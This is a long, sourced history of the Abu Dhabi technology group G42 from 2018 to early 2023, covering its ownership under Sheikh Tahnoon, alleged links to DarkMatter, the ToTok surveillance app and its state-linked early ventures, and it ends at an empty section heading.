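# The founding and early history of G42 in Abu Dhabi, 2018 to early 2023

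## Who founded G42 in 2018, and who controlled it?

G42, short for Group 42, is a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), that works in artificial intelligence, cloud computing and data analysis. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a brother of the country's president and has been national security adviser since 2016. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, came to the Emirates from an American software company. In a 2023 article for its fifth anniversary, G42 said it had grown from a team of 30 to more than 22,000 staff. By 2024 it had a $1.5 billion deal with Microsoft, according to TIME.

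G42's ownership had become an international issue by late 2023, when The Wire China, an online magazine about Chinese business, wrote of concern in American intelligence that China might use the company to obtain sensitive technology. How serious that risk is depends partly on who controls G42, and the evidence on that goes back to its first years, before generative AI (systems that produce text and images) dominated its business.

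### Abu Dhabi in 2018

When G42 began in 2018, its future chairman, Tahnoon, was the brother of Mohamed bin Zayed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, who in practice governed the UAE. They are two of the six sons of Sheikh Zayed, the country's first president, and Fatima bint Mubarak. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates under hereditary rulers. Abu Dhabi is the largest and has most of the oil, and its rulers, who come from the Al Nahyan family, have also been presidents of the federation since its creation in 1971. The president in 2018 was Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, but a stroke in January 2014 had taken him out of daily government. Mohamed had run the country from day to day since then, according to the Associated Press article *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* (January 2020). Mohamed became president in 2022.

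In October 2017 the federal government launched a national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy. It aimed to make the UAE a world leader in AI by 2031 and to bring AI into healthcare, education, transport, energy and government services. The government also appointed the world's first minister of state for AI. This was very good timing for a company selling AI to ministries and state firms, but G42's anniversary article does not present the company as a product of the strategy. The article does credit G42 with advancing the country's digital transformation.

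Public and family money are hard to separate in Abu Dhabi. The emirate invests much of its oil income through sovereign wealth funds, which are government-owned investment funds such as Mubadala. Members of the ruling family also own large companies in their own names, and the same people often run both the funds and the companies. Sources classify Tahnoon's private holding company, Royal Group, differently. Preqin's *Royal Group*, an entry in a database for investors, classes it as a single-family office that manages Tahnoon's wealth, while Global SWF, a firm that tracks sovereign funds, counts it as a state investor. In 2024, Global SWF attributed two-thirds of the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, then worth $779 billion, to "domestic Sovereign Investors". Royal Group and its subsidiaries accounted for 29%, compared with 14% for ADQ, a state holding company, and 4% for Mubadala.

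### Tahnoon's offices and businesses

Tahnoon, born in 1968, was a businessman before he was a security official. He founded First Gulf Bank in 1992. He chaired the Presidential Aviation Authority from 2009 to 2013, became deputy national security adviser in March 2013, and became national security adviser in February 2016. He held one of the most sensitive jobs in the state and had substantial private interests two years before G42 was founded.

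Later profiles tend to list many more titles, but he did not hold all of them in 2018, so the full list overstates his power at the time. By 2021 he chaired ADQ, First Abu Dhabi Bank (the country's largest lender) and International Holding Company (IHC), a listed conglomerate. In 2023 he took over the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign fund much larger than ADQ, and became deputy ruler of the emirate.

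Tahnoon's link to IHC runs through Royal Group. Pipeline Road's *Al Nahyan Royal Group*, a directory entry that relies on the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, says that Royal Group holds most of Pal Group, which holds most of IHC. (In September 2026 IHC announced that a trust now sits above Royal Group. Tahnoon is the ultimate beneficial owner of that too.) The chairman of a sovereign fund manages the government's money, while the owner of a holding company manages his own, so establishing who controlled G42 requires knowing which role Tahnoon had there. Accounts of his holdings commonly combine the two. TIME, for instance, calls him the steward of a $1.5 trillion "empire" that includes two sovereign wealth funds and G42.

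### The founding date and the founder

G42 gives 2018 as its founding year, as do TIME and The Wire China. Journalists may have taken the date from the company, so this agreement is limited evidence. Some older accounts say 2017. The two dates could both be right, since a new business can have staff and a plan before it legally exists. A certificate of incorporation would settle when the legal entity was formed. The parent company, Group 42 Holding Ltd, is registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone with its own company law, under the number 000001430, but the number alone does not establish a date. On the available evidence, 2018 is the better choice.

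The Wire China states that Tahnoon founded the company. Other accounts call Peng Xiao the founder. G42's anniversary article names no founder, though it describes Xiao recalling the firm's "humble beginnings" to the staff.

Xiao's career makes him a plausible founder in the sense of having built the company. He went to college and graduate school in the United States, then became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a listed software firm in Virginia. The Wire China cites his LinkedIn page for the MicroStrategy post, so that detail is self-reported. In 2015 he became chief executive of Pegasus, a data analytics subsidiary of the Emirati cybersecurity firm DarkMatter. He was running G42 by January 2020.

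Xiao's career offers no obvious source of capital or political backing, and Tahnoon had both. TIME traces Tahnoon's interest in AI to 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Perhaps the closest description of their roles by someone who knew both men comes from Egon Durban, co-chief executive of the American investment firm Silver Lake. In the announcement of its investment in G42, Silver Lake (2021) quoted Durban crediting Tahnoon with leading the company and Xiao with heading its management. Investors tend to be complimentary in press releases, and this one does not cover 2018. Still, it fits the most likely reading, that Tahnoon sponsored the company and Xiao built it. Nobody has published a founding document that would confirm this.

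### What the company filings show

Control of a company is easier to document than its founding, provided one keeps apart several roles that news reports often run together.

A director manages the company and can sign for it, and a sole director can do both alone. Directors need not own shares, and the shareholders can dismiss them. A registered shareholder is a person or company on the company's list of members, who may be the real owner or may hold the shares on someone else's behalf. A controlling shareholder has enough votes, usually more than half, to appoint and dismiss the directors. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, directly or through other companies.

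In January 2020 the Associated Press reported that the ADGM filings listed a single director for G42, Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi. Bill Marczak, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied Emirati spying operations, identified al-Shamsi as the public relations manager of Tahnoon's office. The AP had checked the filings because of ToTok, a calling app that American officials had described as a spying tool and whose sole registered shareholder was G42. Marczak found that two companies connected with the app also had a single director each, Tahnoon's adopted son at one and a Royal Group executive at the other.

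A public relations manager is an odd choice for sole director of an AI company, and Xiao was already its chief executive, which suggests that al-Shamsi held the directorship for someone else. He may also have been a member of staff who lent his name while the company was being set up, before it had a proper board. In either case, he came from Tahnoon's office if Marczak identified him correctly. The directorship is on record, but the identification is Marczak's alone. Royal Group and Emirati officials did not answer the agency's requests for comment, and G42 replied only to deny any connection with DarkMatter.

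The ADGM filing links G42's management to Tahnoon's staff but does not show who owned the shares. A separate record should have covered that. ADGM had beneficial ownership rules from 2018, the year G42 was founded, as shown in its *Monetary Penalty Notice* to another company, Union 48 Leasing. The rules referred to a record of beneficial owners and set a 15-day deadline for acting on changes to it. The fine for missing the requirement was $300. Regulations from 2022 now require such a record, according to ADGM's *Beneficial Ownership Guidance Note* (2026). The Associated Press cited no such record for G42.

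The best evidence on ownership comes from the United States, and G42 supplied it more or less by accident. On May 31, 2022 a subsidiary called G42 Investments AI Holding agreed to buy $25 million of shares in vTv Therapeutics, a small drug developer in North Carolina. The purchase gave it 13.4% of vTv's Class A common stock. American law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose who stands behind the purchase, and G42 Investments' *Schedule 13D* (2022), dated June 10, did so. From the top down, the chain is as follows:

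- Tahnoon is the ultimate beneficial owner of RGH1 Investment SPV RSC Ltd, a holding vehicle in ADGM that the filing calls "Royal Group".
- RGH1 is the majority shareholder of Group 42 Holding Ltd, the parent company of G42.
- Group 42 Holding owns all of G42 Investments, which holds the vTv shares.

A second form from the same day, G42 Investments' *Initial Statement of Beneficial Ownership of Securities* (2022), describes Group 42 as "controlled by its majority shareholder", RGH1.

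These filings deserve more weight than a press release or an unnamed official because the company made them about itself and the form carries a warning that intentional misstatements are federal crimes. However, they give no percentage for RGH1's holding, which could be anything above half. They establish that RGH1 belongs to Tahnoon, but not how it fits into the wider Royal Group. Tahnoon signed neither filing. Martin Edelman, an American lawyer and a director of G42 Investments, signed the Schedule 13D for him under a power of attorney that another man had signed on Tahnoon's behalf.

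The text and cover pages also differ slightly on Tahnoon's power over the vTv shares. The text describes him as having "sole dispositive and voting control", meaning that he alone decides how to vote the shares and whether to sell them. The cover pages list his sole voting power as zero and put all 10,386,274 shares under shared power, presumably because he and his subsidiary were reporting together. This inconsistency does not affect the chain of ownership. The phrase about sole control refers only to the vTv shares, so it does not show that Tahnoon alone controls everything G42 does.

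The larger problem is that the filings describe June 2022, not 2018. By 2022 G42 had brought in at least two outside investors. Mubadala became a minority shareholder through a deal in 2020, as reported in OER Live's *Mubadala takes stake in G42*, and Silver Lake followed in 2021. New investors normally reduce the existing shareholders' stakes, so if RGH1 still had a majority after both deals, it or whoever held its shares before probably had a larger one at the start. Given this and the director from Tahnoon's office in the 2020 report, it is fairly safe to infer that Tahnoon probably controlled G42 from the beginning.

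### The board of April 2021

Silver Lake's announcement of April 14, 2021 named five board members, compared with the single director of the year before. It said that the members "include" these five, so there may have been others. The Associated Press gave no registration number for the company it had looked up, so the filing and the board may belong to different companies within the group.

Tahnoon, the national security adviser, chaired the board of a company that handled government data. His government role and his ownership explain his seat equally well, so it is not possible to tell which was the reason. Xiao held the usual management seat as chief executive, and Durban joined because Silver Lake had invested. Khaldoon Al Mubarak was chief executive of Mubadala, which had become a shareholder a few months earlier, so his seat also looks like the usual right of an investor, but the government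 of Abu Dhabi owned Mubadala.

Jassem Al Zaabi chaired the Abu Dhabi Department of Finance, and the announcement mentions no stake held by that department. Unlike Al Mubarak's, his presence can't be explained by a disclosed shareholding, so it is the clearest sign that the emirate's government had a say in the company as a government, not only as a shareholder. The announcement gives no reason for his presence. The department might have wanted oversight of a firm that was taking on public work, or Tahnoon might simply have wanted him.

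All five were still on the board at its year-end meeting in 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Edelman, the lawyer who had signed for Tahnoon in 2022.

### Private, state-owned or family-controlled?

G42 is best described as controlled by one member of the ruling family, with the state as a minority shareholder from 2020.

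Group 42 Holding is a private limited company, so "private" is legally correct, but the word misleadingly suggests distance from the government, whose national security adviser chaired and controlled the company. There is a stronger case for "state-owned". Global SWF lists G42 among Abu Dhabi's "national champions", large companies partly owned by its sovereign investors, and if Royal Group counts as a sovereign investor, as Global SWF treats it, most of G42 was in state hands. But the American filings name Tahnoon, not a government, as the ultimate owner, and a fund that held its shares for the state would normally name the state. Calling G42 state-owned in its early years therefore requires arguing that Tahnoon's property and Abu Dhabi's are the same. That argument is plausible in a hereditary monarchy, but it cannot be settled from the company's papers.

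The choice of label may matter less in practice than it seems. A foreign government worried about where G42's data went would have had much the same worry under any label, because the person who controlled the votes was also in charge of national security.

The filings do not show who paid for the first 30 employees, or whether RGH1 bought its shares with Tahnoon's own funds. The minority investors' rights are also unknown. Silver Lake kept its terms private, and shareholders with small stakes can negotiate vetoes over important decisions. G42's ADGM record of beneficial owners for 2018, if it kept one as the rules required, would at least show who was listed as the ultimate owner in the company's first year.

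## Did G42 grow out of DarkMatter?

Critics usually trace G42's staff and products to DarkMatter, the Emirati cybersecurity firm whose subsidiary Pegasus employed Peng Xiao before G42 did. The fullest version of the claim is that G42 inherited DarkMatter's people, its technology and its purpose of surveillance for the state. In January 2020 G42 told the Associated Press that it had "no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever".

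That denial is too broad, at least about staff, because G42 probably absorbed Pegasus or a good part of its team. There is little evidence that technology passed from one company to the other, and the claim about purpose comes mainly from anonymous American officials.

### DarkMatter and Pegasus

DarkMatter presented itself as a cybersecurity consultancy that protected governments and companies. But according to BuzzFeed News' *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company* (2020), a Reuters investigation published in January 2019 found that DarkMatter had recruited former operatives of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service, to spy on suspected militants, other governments and human rights activists. The State Department later fined former American employees of DarkMatter for violating the Arms Export Control Act, according to the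 House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). Those fines concern individuals and have no direct bearing on G42.

Pegasus, which is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of that name, sold software that combined large amounts of data from many sources and searched them for patterns. In 2015, the year Xiao became chief executive, Pegasus opened a subsidiary in China called Pegasus Technology Beijing. The Wire China found corporate records that listed Xiao as the subsidiary's executive director, but could not establish what the subsidiary did.

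In April 2017 Pegasus signed a memorandum of understanding with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei at a Huawei conference in Dubai. The press release, which Zawya (2017) published, describes Pegasus as "a DarkMatter company". The two firms planned to combine Huawei's Public Safety Cloud with Pegasus's analytics, which could reportedly process billions of data points a day, and to sell the result for "smart" and "safe" cities. That means feeding a city's data into one system for its managers and police. In the release, Huawei manager Sun Zhenjian mentioned a "Policing Big Data Cloud" and said he hoped Pegasus would help improve such services.

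A memorandum of this kind usually records an intention to cooperate and creates few obligations, so the release is weak evidence that the two companies built anything. But it is good evidence of the market Pegasus wanted to enter, because the company described that market itself. The American sanctions on Huawei, which Fortune (2023) dates to 2020, came later.

### The staff who moved

Xiao is the obvious link, since he ran Pegasus and then G42. Like Xiao, the engineer Zhou Xiaodong worked at both MicroStrategy and Pegasus. He then became chief technology officer of Presight, G42's data analytics company. Executives often take trusted colleagues with them, so these two careers could show only that Xiao rehired people he knew.

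Li Xiaoxu's case is harder to explain that way. In 2023 The Wire China found Li listed as general manager of Beijing Qingzi, a G42 subsidiary, and as supervisor of Pegasus Technology Beijing. (A supervisor in a Chinese company monitors its directors and managers.) The same data still listed Xiao as executive director of the Pegasus subsidiary. Either that subsidiary had stayed with DarkMatter and two G42 managers held posts in it, or G42 had taken over a piece of DarkMatter. The only innocent explanation is that the subsidiary was dormant and nobody had updated its records, which does happen.

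G42 may have meant in 2020 that neither company owned shares in the other, and nothing in these records contradicts that. But G42 did not answer the Associated Press's further questions. Later that year, BuzzFeed News reported that G42 shared "a number of staff" with DarkMatter, including Xiao, but named no other shared employee. G42 declined to comment. The wording of the report suggests that Xiao still worked for both companies, whereas other reports say he formerly worked at Pegasus.

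G42 may have taken in a whole unit of DarkMatter, not just a few managers. Bill Marczak, the Berkeley computer scientist who had identified G42's sole director, told the cybersecurity podcast Malicious Life that the Emirati authorities had apparently reorganised DarkMatter after the Reuters report and sent its units to various other companies, and that G42 appeared to have received one. He did not name the unit, but Pegasus seems the most likely, given where Xiao and Zhou went.

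G42 already existed in 2018, and Reuters published its report in January 2019. If Marczak has the sequence right, G42 cannot have been founded to take in units displaced by the scandal, although it may have taken them in within a year. The claim that G42 absorbed part of DarkMatter therefore fits the chronology better than the claim that it was DarkMatter under a new name.

Two later publications go further than Marczak without adding much evidence. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019 and that G42 "reportedly subsumed" large parts of it. CSIS researchers had interviewed G42 executives and Emirati officials, but the report does not attribute this claim to any of them. The claim follows a summary of a magazine profile of Tahnoon, so it probably repeats press reporting.

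In a January 2024 letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described DarkMatter in the present tense as "a corporate affiliate of G42", years after the firm dissolved, according to CSIS. The committee referred to documents it had reviewed but cited none that showed common ownership. It also asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on five companies in China and Hong Kong with "DarkMatter" in their names. It described Song-Chun Zhu, a Chinese AI scientist, as a research collaborator of DarkMatter, but it identified no ownership link between the five companies and the Emirati firm, and they may be unrelated apart from the name.

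A more specific version of the claim, that Pegasus became Pax AI, a G42 analytics company, is plausible but unconfirmed. A company that changes its name normally keeps its registration number, and the register records the change, so a renaming would be easy to prove. Neither The Wire China's review of corporate records nor the committee's letter mentions Pax AI, and Marczak did not mention it on the podcast. The committee still listed Pegasus Technology (Beijing) under that name in 2024, so at least the Chinese subsidiary had not been renamed.

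The case that G42 inherited DarkMatter's technology is even weaker. Presight sells data analysis to police forces, much as Pegasus planned to, and Zhou's career connects the two. But similar products from the same engineers don't necessarily share code.

### ToTok and the ban on calling apps

The best-known evidence about G42's purpose concerns ToTok, a free calling and messaging app that reached the Apple and Google stores in 2019. ToTok's calls worked in the UAE, where WhatsApp and Skype calls do not and Apple sells its devices without FaceTime. Its co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, told the Associated Press that Emirati telecommunications regulators had approved the app quickly, and suggested that its small market share posed little threat to the country's two telecom companies, both majority-owned by the government. Established competitors had sought the same permission for years.

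State-linked media promoted the app, and millions of people downloaded it within several months. Many were foreign workers who wanted to call home. By December 2019 it had more than 32,000 reviews in Apple's store and had been the top trending app in Dubai.

On December 22, 2019, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. According to Fortune (2019), the newspaper relied on its own investigation and on American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment. The Times also described Breej Holding, which published the app in Apple's store, as "most likely a front company affiliated with DarkMatter". Because the officials were unnamed and the assessment was secret, outsiders could not check the finding or how confident the intelligence agencies were in it.

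Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores around the time of the report. An unnamed American diplomat told the Associated Press that embassy and consular staff had orders to delete the app from government devices, which suggests that the US government took the allegation seriously. Google let ToTok back into its store in January 2020, after an update added a dialog box asking users for permission to access and sync their contacts. The security writer Graham Cluley reported that Google removed it again in February.

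Meanwhile, the records of ToTok and Breej Holding disappeared from ADGM's online company register. They came back on the evening of December 31, after an Associated Press journalist had asked about them. An ADGM spokeswoman blamed a "data migration" problem. That is possible, but the timing was remarkable, and it would help to know whether other companies' records also disappeared. The restored entries listed G42 as ToTok's only registered shareholder, which was damaging to G42.

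### Surveillance without a hidden exploit

Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker whom the New York Times had asked for help, did the most detailed technical examination of the app. In *Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business*, Wardle (2019) describes installing the iPhone version on a phone from which he had removed Apple's restrictions. He then decrypted the program and passed the phone's internet traffic through his own computer to read what the app sent.

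ToTok asked for access to the microphone, camera, photos, calendar, contacts and location. Each request came with an ordinary reason. The app wanted contacts to find friends who used it, for example, and location to show the local weather. Once a user agreed, it behaved as follows:

- It uploaded the entire address book to a ToTok server. Wardle's two test contacts arrived there with their names, phone numbers and employer.
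- It sent the phone's exact coordinates in a request for the weather. That request went to what looks like a weather company's server, so it does not by itself prove that ToTok received them.
- It encrypted photos before uploading them for delivery. Wardle could not determine whether the encryption was end-to-end, meaning that only the sender and recipient can unlock a message. Without that protection, whoever runs the servers can potentially read everything.

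An uploaded address book also exposes people who never installed the app. With enough address books, an intelligence service can work out who knows whom across much of a population.

Wardle found no exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), backdoor or malware in ToTok, and argued that a government would not need them because it could block the popular calling apps, offer a free one that works, and wait for people to hand over their data. He compared this approach to the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, describing it as a cheap first phase that identifies people of interest, whom the state can then hack individually at much greater expense. On this theory, ToTok would have complemented the kind of hacking that Reuters attributed to DarkMatter.

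Wardle took only a quick first look, however, as he had limited time and the app contained more than 25 megabytes of code. More importantly, examining a phone cannot reveal what happens to data after it reaches a server. His analysis therefore shows that ToTok could have served mass surveillance, but the allegation that it did still depends on the unnamed officials and the newspaper's own investigation.

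Ziani quoted Wardle's statement that ToTok "simply does what it claims to do" as though Wardle had cleared the app. He left out the next sentence, in which Wardle called this legitimate functionality "the genius of the whole mass surveillance operation". Wardle complained on Malicious Life that the quotation was out of context. Ziani's claim that ToTok required the same access as other communication apps was better supported, and is close to Wardle's own point. He also denied that the company collected conversations, a denial that Wardle's analysis can neither confirm nor refute.

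The Associated Press quoted "Emirati authorities", without naming a regulator, as insisting that they "prohibit any kind of data breach and unlawful interception". Interception that the state itself had authorised would presumably be lawful, so this reply does not contradict the charge.

### The companies behind the app

Marczak traced the app to Tahnoon through the sole directors of three companies, whose names appear in the ADGM register.

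| Company | Connection with ToTok | Sole director | Director's link to Tahnoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breej Holding Ltd | Developer named in Apple's store | Hassan al-Rumaithi | Adopted son |
| ToTok Technology Ltd | Name on security certificates in the app's code | Osama al-Ahdali | Executive at Royal Group |
| Group 42 | ToTok's sole registered shareholder | Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi | Public relations manager of Tahnoon's office |

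Marczak identified the links in the last column himself, and he explained on Malicious Life how he had found the first. The date of birth on Al-Rumaithi's voter registration matched the one in news articles about a martial arts fighter of the same name, whom the articles described as Tahnoon's adopted son. Because both the name and the birthday match, a mistake is unlikely. Even if one of the other two identifications were wrong, the pattern would be hard to explain by chance.

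According to Marczak, G42 did more than hold shares. He said ToTok's developers had first called the app "Group 42 IM", and he thought the same team had probably worked for both companies. Ziani's LinkedIn page gave his previous job as marketing and communications manager at G42. (The podcast's narrator also states that G42 changed its name to Breej Holding. That must be a mistake, since the register listed them as separate companies with different directors.) Ziani told the Associated Press that he had not known about any ties to Tahnoon or to Emirati intelligence. He also said there was another substantial investor, but would not identify them. As G42 was the only registered shareholder, that investor must have put money in some other way, perhaps through G42 or as a loan.

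None of these records mentions DarkMatter. They connect ToTok to G42 and to the family and staff of Tahnoon, who was both G42's chairman and the national security adviser. The link to DarkMatter depends on Xiao's career, Marczak's belief that a unit had moved, and the New York Times's judgement about Breej. In January 2020 G42 denied a link to DarkMatter but did not address ToTok.

As far as anyone has shown, the app's technology did not come from DarkMatter either. Wardle found the name YeeCall throughout the code and concluded that ToTok was largely an existing Chinese calling app. ToTok's executives acknowledged using technology from the company behind it, Beijing Yeecall, which two former Huawei executives had founded. ToTok's other co-founder, Long Ruan, had spent four years at YeeCall, most recently as chief operations officer. Wardle suggested that Breej might have licensed the code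 as a quick and cheap way to get a working product.

Marczak also said that in 2012 researchers traced spyware on an Emirati activist's computer to Hacking Team, an Italian supplier, and to Tahnoon's offices. Leaked documents later showed that an entity under Tahnoon had bought licences to spy on 1,000 people at once. If this is right, Tahnoon was involved in surveillance at least six years before G42 was founded, and any surveillance purpose at G42 could have come from him, as its controlling owner, rather than from DarkMatter.

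### What American intelligence looked for later

When American agencies examined G42 again, their main concern was China. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese firms, and that the CIA had produced a classified report on Xiao. Xiao told a conference in Abu Dhabi that week that he had seen the report but had not "finished reading" it because, according to Fortune, "something more important happened". The report he had seen was presumably the newspaper's article, since the CIA's was secret.

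In its January 2024 letter, the House committee cited DarkMatter and Pegasus among its reasons for asking the Commerce Department to investigate G42. G42's *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter* "categorically" denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry. In July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published lawmakers' request for a formal intelligence assessment of G42, which also concerned its ties to the Chinese Communist Party and armed forces.

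In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E* reported that the CIA had sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether the United States could trust G42 with advanced technology. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the article, Gannon worked under diplomatic cover at the American embassy and looked into Tahnoon, Xiao and the company's past dealings with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses. He gradually became a go-between, telling Emirati officials what changes Washington wanted. G42 then replaced Chinese equipment and accepted new security requirements, and the operation reportedly helped ease American suspicions. The summary mentions neither DarkMatter nor ToTok, so it is unclear whether Gannon investigated the company's origins or only its Chinese suppliers and partners.

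## What did the early company do, and who paid for it?

In its first years, G42's main business was combining data that clients kept in separate systems, analysing the data with machine learning, and supplying the computers that stored and processed it. Nearly every publicly named early client was a state body or a state-owned company. G42 has not published what they paid, so the best financial evidence comes from the audited accounts of Presight, its data analytics company.

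### The product

*Initiation Coverage Presight AI Holding PLC* (2024), a research note for investors from FAB Securities, gives the clearest description of Presight's platform, TAQ. The platform combines a client's data, which may be text, images, sound, video, numbers or map coordinates, and applies models from a library of more than 100. A city, for example, may have several camera networks, each with its own software. Presight connects them to one system, where computer vision (software that interprets images) can recognise faces, detect incidents and monitor crowds. Other models read identity documents, turn speech into text or look for unusual patterns. The client can run the system on its own premises or pay to have it hosted.

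The customers include police and security agencies, the market that DarkMatter's subsidiary Pegasus had aimed at. The note lists "target identification and prediction" among the tools for these agencies.

FAB Securities is part of First Abu Dhabi Bank, which Tahnoon chaired by 2021. Its note recommends buying the shares, so its praise for the products is weak evidence. The note also describes the 2024 product range, which included generative AI tools added later. But Presight's accounts for 2021 and 2022 describe much the same core business, a single line of "artificial intelligence, machine learning, data analytics and hosting".

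Presight (2023) says it was conceived in 2020, and much less is known about what G42 sold before then. In December 2019, Xiao said G42 already had clients in healthcare, utilities and aviation, but did not name them.

### Research and computing capacity

G42's research arm was the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2018. Its head was Ling Shao, a professor of computer vision from the University of East Anglia in England. According to his CV, published by USERN, he started in February 2018 and led more than 100 scientists and engineers. The institute's recruitment page, *Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence*, describes work on computer vision, machine learning and medical imaging, including projects with hospital doctors. The institute offered recruits access to 100 Nvidia DGX-1 servers, which are built for training AI models, and to "massive data from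 different resources".

That page does not mention G42, but a later profile on the job site Naukrigulf, *Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the institute "a G42 company". It is unclear whether G42 owned the institute from the start, or who paid for the servers. Shao also became the first provost of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which G42 had helped to launch. MBZUAI made the institute its partner in supervising doctoral students.

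In November 2019, G42's Artemis supercomputer, built with Nvidia, entered the TOP500 (2019) ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in 26th place. Its measured speed was 7.26 petaflops, or 7.26 million billion calculations a second. G42 (2019) said it was the first organisation based in the UAE to reach the top 100.

TOP500's *Group 42* also lists POD3, a Huawei cluster from the same year with about a quarter of Artemis's speed. G42 was therefore buying both American and Chinese computers four years before the US government pressed it to choose. It promised in 2019 to expand its supercomputing "rapidly", but Artemis was still its highest-ranked machine in November 2022, by then in 81st place. Owners enter the ranking voluntarily, so G42 may have had faster computers that it never submitted.

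### Ventures with ADNOC and ADDH

G42 announced two ventures with state companies within six weeks in late 2019. The better documented one is AIQ, which develops AI for the oil and gas industry. On November 12, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC, 2019) said it had agreed to form the venture. G42 would contribute its computing clusters, data scientists and engineers, and in return would get access to ADNOC's archives, which held petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data. That access may have been worth more to a young AI company than a fee, because competitors could not easily buy such data.

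ADNOC took 60% of AIQ and G42 took 40%. The board had three members from ADNOC, including the chairman, and two from G42, including Xiao. G42 listed the first projects as drilling performance, reservoir modelling, corrosion detection and product quality. Neither company said how much capital it had put in. ADNOC was AIQ's majority owner and its obvious first customer, so a good part of any profit AIQ made from ADNOC would have gone back to ADNOC.

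AIQ launched in 2020. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ADNOC and Abu Dhabi-Based Group 42 launch AI joint venture* (2020) reported the launch that October, and another trade publication, Offshore Technology, dates ADNOC's statement to October 7. G42's anniversary article gives 2021 as the year AIQ began, but it was written three years after the launch and is less reliable than the reports from the time.

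The second venture, Adalytyx, was meant to supply AI to the companies owned by Abu Dhabi Developmental Holding Company (ADDH), the state holding company later known as ADQ. G42 (2019) announced the agreement on December 23 but did not give the two partners' stakes or any sum of money. The anniversary article praises AIQ at some length but doesn't mention Adalytyx, so the venture may not have achieved much. By 2021 Tahnoon chaired both ADQ and G42, so he was on both sides of any business between them.

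### The pandemic

COVID-19 changed the scale and kind of G42's public work. After announcing partnerships in 2019 that would take months to set up, the company helped run laboratories and a vaccine trial for the whole country in 2020.

G42's main partner in COVID-19 testing was BGI, a Chinese company and the world's largest genetic sequencing firm. Gulf Today's *UAE sets up COVID-19 detection lab in just 14 days* (2020) reported that on March 31, 2020, the two announced a laboratory in Masdar City, a district of Abu Dhabi, that could process tens of thousands of PCR tests a day. PCR tests look for the virus's genetic material in a nose or throat swab. G42 said the partners had built the laboratory "in only 14 days" and that it would use BGI's test kits.

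The 14-day figure comes from the companies themselves. Bloomberg's *Chinese genetic firm BGI raises White House ire* repeats it but credits BGI with building the laboratory, which matters for judging what G42 could do by itself. BGI probably supplied most of the technical knowledge, because running a large PCR laboratory requires a sequencing firm's skills more than an AI company's. Bloomberg also reported that BGI had won contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The split of the Emirati money between BGI and G42 is not known.

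The vaccine work began in June 2020, when G42 signed an agreement with China National Biotec Group, part of the Chinese state-owned drug company Sinopharm. The vaccine used inactivated virus, which can no longer reproduce, and was ready for a phase III trial, the large final test of whether a vaccine protects people. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE launches world's first phase III clinical trial of inactivated COVID-19 vaccine* (2020), G42 would lead the trial's operations in the UAE under official supervision.

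Barrington and Cornwell (2020) reported for Reuters, in *China's Sinopharm begins late stage trial of COVID-19 vaccine in UAE*, that the trial started on July 15 and was to use up to 15,000 volunteers. G42 Healthcare, a subsidiary, ran it with SEHA, the state hospital company. G42 later extended the trial to Bahrain. Gulf News' *Trials are for the world's first Phase III trials of COVID-19 vaccine* says G42 was "sponsoring" the Emirati trials. The sponsor of a medical trial takes responsibility for it and often pays for it, but the newspaper may have used the word loosely. If it was right, G42 spent its own money on the trials, and the return came later through Hayat Biotech, a joint venture with Sinopharm to make the vaccine in the UAE.

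### The genome programme

BGI and G42 had started working together before the pandemic. In December 2019 the Abu Dhabi Department of Health announced a programme to build a reference genome for Emiratis, a standard that doctors could compare a patient's DNA with. The department led the programme, G42 carried it out, and BGI and the British company Oxford Nanopore supplied sequencing technology. Caixin Global's *Chinese Genome Sequencing Firm to Supply Tech to Abu Dhabi* (2019) reported that Artemis would analyse the results.

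The larger Emirati Genome Program followed the pilot in January 2021, when G42 Healthcare formally opened a sequencing centre in Masdar City. By then the centre had analysed more than 1,000 genomes, according to the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *DoH Chairman inaugurates G42 Healthcare's Omics Centre of Excellence* (2021). The department's chairman, Abdullah bin Mohammed Al Hamed, who had been the first volunteer in the vaccine trial, also gave the first blood sample. The National's *Personalised medicine a step closer as 800,000 Emiratis contribute to genome programme* (2025) later reported more than 800,000 participants, out of about a million citizens.

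The UAE Government's *Research in the field of health* calls the programme a "strategic public-private partnership" between the department and G42, but gives no price. The arrangement made a company controlled by the national security adviser a custodian of the population's genetic samples. According to the department's statement, the centre relied on G42 Healthcare's store of biological samples, and its planned uses included forensics, medicine and food security. The privacy of the genome data therefore depended on rules inside the Emirati state and G42 that outsiders had little means of checking, though this does not show that security agencies had access to the data.

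### The test kits sent to Nevada

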